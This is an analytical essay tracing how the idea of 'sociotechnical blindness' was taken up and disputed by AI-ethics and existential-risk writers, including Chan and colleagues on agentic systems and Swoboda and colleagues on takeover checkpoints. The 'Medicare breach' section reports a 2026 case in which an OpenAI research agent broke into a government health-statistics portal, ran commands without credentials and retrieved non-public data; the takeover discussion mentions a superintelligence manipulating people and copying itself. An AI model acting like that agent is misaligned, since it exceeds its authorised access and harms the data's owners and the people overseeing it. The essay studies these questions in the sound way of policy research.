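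Daniel Leufer also adopted the label in AI Myths, his 2020 project to correct common misconceptions. He quotes the original definition and applies it to headlines such as one in *Fast Company* that said AI can now design cities. Researchers had in fact used machine learning to analyse which pictures of streets people found beautiful, and then to edit pictures of "ugly" streets to match. Once readers know this, they can ask who rated the pictures. If the raters were mostly young, white and middle class, a city that used the tool might further gentrification.

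Leufer keeps the original meaning, because the headline leaves out the people who built and used the system, but he applies it to a different group and a different harm. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio wrote about researchers whose blindness led to exaggerated fear, while Leufer writes about readers who miss the decisions behind a system and so take its output to be objective. The same omission can therefore make people too frightened or too trusting, and correcting it will not always make them less worried.

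AI Myths also covers hidden labour, but under a separate heading and drawing on the writer Astra Taylor, who uses "fauxtomation" for supposed automation that relies on unnoticed human work. Leufer's examples include badly paid data labelling and the reviewers who listen to recordings from voice assistants, including some of conversations with doctors. These workers fit the wording of the 2017 definition, which covers "all of the human actors involved", but they fit its purpose less well, because Johnson and Verdicchio were looking for people whose decisions make them responsible. The main concern about hidden workers is how companies treat them, and it would be perverse to trace a harmful system back to someone paid very little to label pictures.

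In the site's section on legal personality for AI, Rachel Jang warns that companies could use that status to avoid liability for systems they had designed. Johnson and Verdicchio give a similar reason for not blaming Volkswagen's imaginary AI.

### The sociotechnical outlook without the term

Alan Chan and his colleagues later accepted the term but rejected part of the argument behind it. Many other writers share the general outlook, but it is much older than the 2017 paper, so sharing it is not evidence of the paper's influence. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024), an explainer for the research institute Data & Society, traces the outlook to the Tavistock Institute in Britain after the Second World War. A mine owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output, but they broke up the small teams that the miners had worked in and taken pride in.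 The resulting slowdowns wiped out the gains, and the Tavistock researchers concluded that they had to study the machinery and the teams as a single system.

Several recent works object, as Johnson and Verdicchio did, to language that makes AI sound like a person or an independent force. Mühlhoff (2025) argues against describing AI systems as autonomous agents, and Sanguinetti (2026), in *We're talking about AI all wrong*, calls for stories that present AI as a tool that humans guide. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) treats AI itself as a relationship in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour.

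The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, calls "AI" a marketing term that makes separate, purpose-built technologies look like one flexible learner. That criticism is fair for chess engines and protein-folding programs, but less so for large language models, which can translate, summarise and write code. She also connects the pursuit of generality with the exploitation of data workers, so her concern is closer to Leufer's section on labour than to the 2017 definition.

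Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on how people write about AI risk. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that human-like conceptions of AI were common, and that few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. One author in the sample expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality", which is the slide from machine to human that Johnson and Verdicchio described. The review supports their charge considerably better than the 2017 paper did, because that paper relied on a few chosen texts. But the review excluded books and blogs, where Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate takes place.

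The word "sociotechnical" has spread in policy faster than agreement on its meaning. Chen and Metcalf complain that official documents sometimes leave it undefined, and that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social problems as outside an engineer's job. They want the term used instead to extend responsibility past deployment, to regulators as well as developers. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) conclude from two case studies that getting such ideas into policy depends on researchers building relationships with policymakers, as well as explaining the ideas clearly.

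Chen and Metcalf do not treat this outlook as a reason to dismiss fears about AI. They list "the risk of catastrophic injury to humanity", along with harm to workers and marginalised groups, among the harms that regulators and technologists try to reduce by overly technical means. A person can fear AI while holding a view of technology similar to the one Johnson and Verdicchio used to argue that public fear was misdirected.

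## Replies from writers on existential risk, and the test of AI agents, 2021–2026

Johnson and Verdicchio had used Yampolskiy's happiness machine as one of their main examples of sociotechnical blindness. Four years later, in *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) mentioned the term only to complain about it. He began this survey of the case against worrying about AI with the names that sceptics call people who do worry. He listed "sociotechnical blindness" with "technophobic", "paranoid", "technopanic" and "AI anxiety", which is the title of Johnson and Verdicchio's companion paper.

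The list treats the term as an insult. Johnson and Verdicchio had given reasons for using it, but Yampolskiy does not discuss them, though his survey does answer some related objections.

### Drives that nobody programmed

One of these objections comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. He argued that evolution gave people the desire for resources and influence because it helped them survive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. Some people expect such drives to appear anyway as sub-goals, so that a robot sent for coffee destroys everything in its path. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be talented enough to build such an effective robot, yet stupid enough to leave out the obvious safeguards.

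Yampolskiy answers in one sentence that LeCun dismisses research indicating that these drives appear for game-theoretic and economic reasons. This addresses the first half of the objection, much as Omohundro's chess robot did, but not the half about careless engineers. He comes closer to addressing that half in his reply to another sceptic, Alexander Kruel, who argued that an AI has to be good at understanding what people mean to survive research and the market. Yampolskiy replies that almost all existing software is evidence of how poor that selection process is, and that software companies routinely make customers agree that the product comes with no guarantee of working.

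That reply suggests that Yampolskiy and his critics disagree more about how competent the humans involved are than about whether humans are involved.

Johnson and Verdicchio's best answer is that they qualified their claim. They wrote that self-protection in a robot would come from human instructions "at the current state of technological development". Yampolskiy invokes research on what a sufficiently capable agent would do, so both claims could be true in 2017. Johnson and Verdicchio could add that somebody has to decide to build such an agent. But a claim about the current state of technology stops applying when the technology changes, and the fears they wanted to calm were about later machines.

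The two sides hardly differ over people who build dangerous AI on purpose. Yampolskiy considers this possibility the strongest argument against scepticism, and Johnson and Verdicchio approved of the open letter against autonomous weapons for a similar reason. Yampolskiy lists "Malevolent use of AI is a human problem, not a computer problem" as an objection, but leaves it for future work.

### Agency without blame

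Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, engage with the 2017 paper much more directly. They quote its statement that the behaviour of artefacts is "in the control of the humans that design them" and reject it, particularly for machine learning. They are also concerned with harm to marginalised communities and the concentration of power, and their paper is not mainly about extinction.

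By "algorithmic systems" they mean artefacts alone. Instead of asking whether an artefact is an agent, they list four characteristics that give it more agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** it can accomplish a goal without anyone specifying how.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its purpose were to achieve a particular measurable objective.
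- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic program needs only the topic, and the user may not be able to tell it which papers are relevant. They call a factory robot autonomous because it may run for a long time without an operator, but they don't call it an agent because it affects only the product in front of it.

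Johnson and Verdicchio would recognise much of this. In 2017 they described AI research as designing artefacts that can reach a goal even though no programmer has specified every step, which is nearly the definition of underspecification. So they cannot have meant that designers dictate every step. Read charitably, they meant that designers set the outer limits of what an artefact can do, and could have set narrower ones.

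The dispute is then over how much those limits matter once an artefact learns. Johnson and Verdicchio held that the range of possible outputs depends on "the parameters in the instructions of the program" and on the hardware. This describes a thermostat well, because a person entered its parameters. The designers of a neural network choose its structure, its training data and the score that training should improve, but the training process sets the values of the parameters, often billions of them.

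A language model is still limited to producing text. But if its developers let it send that text to a browser or a command line, it can do most of what a person can do at a computer, and it is hard to know in advance what a trained model will do with that freedom. Chan and colleagues mention a modest case, which they distinguish from a bug. Depending on its training, an algorithm meant to predict users' interests may shift those interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

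They side with Johnson and Verdicchio on responsibility. They compare people and artefacts to principals and agents in economics, where a principal delegates a task without saying how to do it. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Similarly, a company can be held responsible for what its software does. They want to hold developers, companies and regulators accountable, and to look at economic incentives and company culture. This is close to the position Johnson and Verdicchio reached in 2018 with the Volkswagen case.

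Chan and colleagues also discuss Leufer's view that talk of AI agency is a myth that hides human agency. They "strongly agree" that sociotechnical blindness is a real problem, but conclude that it is a reason to study machine agency, because someone who thinks a machine cannot have agency will not notice when people are handing their own agency to it.

Johnson and Verdicchio could answer that the public will understand "agency" just as it understood "autonomy", however researchers define it. The evidence on this is thin, and the two studies that Chan and colleagues cite do not clearly support the worry. In one, a survey about fictional robots, respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible, not the robots. In the other, people in emergencies trusted robots too much and followed them into further danger, because they assumed that someone capable and responsible had designed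 them.

### If every harm traces back to a person

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct and criticize three arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs. They do not cite Johnson and Verdicchio, but two of the arguments resemble the 2017 paper closely enough that the criticisms also apply to it. Applying them this way is an inference, and they do not fit at every point.

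They call one of the two the argument from human frailty, where frailty includes ignorance, recklessness, selfishness and the failings of organisations. It runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. There is therefore little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

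Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. They imagine researchers who work separately and do nothing unreasonable, but whose results become dangerous in combination. Progress may also come partly from AI itself. A defender can reply that carelessly combining results or delegating research to machines is also a human failing. But a defender who always replies this way must say that every harm from any technology comes from human frailty, if the decisions are traced back far enough. The premise is then trivially true and of no use in deciding what to do about AI in particular.

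This applies well to Johnson and Verdicchio, who wrote that the origin of a robot's drive "can always be traced back to the choice of a human designer". If nothing could count as an exception to this claim, we can't use it to tell a safe robot from a dangerous one.

Johnson and Verdicchio's best answer is that they trace decisions to find the people who could have decided differently. Tracing a crash to the manager who cancelled the brake inspections is useful, while "human error" is too vague to help. Whether the method is trivial therefore depends on how specific its results are in a given case.

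Johnson and Verdicchio also do not need the argument's conclusion. In 2017 they wrote that futuristic thinking has "an important role to play" in developing technology, and that readers might take the scenarios as cautionary tales about how not to design AI. This is compatible with a further objection from Swoboda and colleagues, that we may need to study the doomsday scenarios to find out which human failings matter most.

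The other argument is that people could stop at any of several checkpoints before a superintelligence could destroy humanity. They would first have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, perhaps give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice was simply not to build such a machine. Johnson and Verdicchio make much the same point when they describe a "myriad of decisions" between present and futuristic AI.

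Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are of little use, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and leave copies of itself in many places. This argument relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly ask how a machine would come to have all those abilities at once.

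Swoboda and colleagues consider the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous. This is difficult because new abilities have appeared in large models without warning and developers understand little of how the models work. People would also have to cooperate, even though each company gains by playing down the risk and carrying on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory joined.

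Johnson and Verdicchio can reply that identifiable people at the laboratories chose not to pause. This supports their claim that no future is inevitable, but it gives the public no reason to be less afraid.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 allows a more concrete test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

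OpenAI later told the agency in charge, Services Australia, that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

The Medicare agent's task was research, which did not require a break-in. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio had reassured readers that Microsoft's chatbot had not learned to get into online banking, but the Medicare agent did something roughly similar. It stayed within its limits only in the sense that it sent messages to other computers, which its developers had enabled it to do.

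The case also supports part of Omohundro's argument, since his chess robot broke into computers to pursue a harmless goal. It doesn't support the rest, because nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the agent tried to protect itself, gather power or resist anyone. By Chan and colleagues' four marks, the agent had a good deal of agency. It chose its own method, acted directly on someone else's server, and tried a second target when the first attempt failed. It showed less sign of long-term planning, as the break-in seems to have taken about an hour.

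Johnson and Verdicchio would ask who gave the agent the means. No one at Services Australia granted it access. OpenAI ran it with an internet connection and, according to Information Age, without the safeguards typical of public models. The killer chess robot would have needed equipment that chess does not require, but the Medicare agent broke into a government website using the same ability to send requests that it needed to research public spending.

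The critique does, however, apply well to the missing safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) described "a rogue OpenAI model" that had bypassed safeguards. The word "rogue" suggests that the model rebelled, and leaves out the people who decided to run an agent with fewer restrictions than the agents customers use. This omission is sociotechnical blindness in its original sense. The case also partly answers the triviality objection, because the harm can be traced to a particular decision that OpenAI could have made differently.

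OpenAI did not use whatever control it had over the agent on the morning of the breach, and people were slow to notice what had happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Johnson and Verdicchio had suggested that closer observation might have prevented the chatbot's slurs, but no group of people can watch billions of runs as they happen.

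OpenAI apologised for the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent, Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Politicians directed their complaints at the company. Responsibility worked as Johnson and Verdicchio said it should, despite the agent's unexpected behaviour.

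The law was less clear. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. Asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. His government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

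Under such an offence, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had told the model to do harm. The minister for cybersecurity, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun resembles Johnson and Verdicchio's question about the knife in the robot's hand. But the wording of the offence treats the model as acting and the company as responsible for what it does, as Chan and colleagues recommended. The proposal also suggests that Matthias had identified a real problem, at least in the law, because a government that already had a clear way to hold the company criminally responsible would have less reason to consider a new offence.

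### Wider access and longer chains

The Medicare agent was internal, but companies now sell agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a customer's accounts. Customers connect these accounts themselves, because the agents can't do many errands without them.

AI also does a growing share of AI research and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Johnson and Verdicchio's chain of machines designing machines still leads back to a person, but each added link makes it less likely that this person foresaw what the last machine would do. Swoboda and colleagues mentioned progress made by AI as a case where human frailty might not explain every dangerous decision.

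People still make major decisions about this research, including when to start training a new model. A company that postponed a training run to improve safety would be making the kind of choice that Johnson and Verdicchio accused futurists of ignoring. It would also be using the early checkpoint that Swoboda and colleagues thought most promising. But if its competitors carried on, the delay might do little to postpone dangerous AI.
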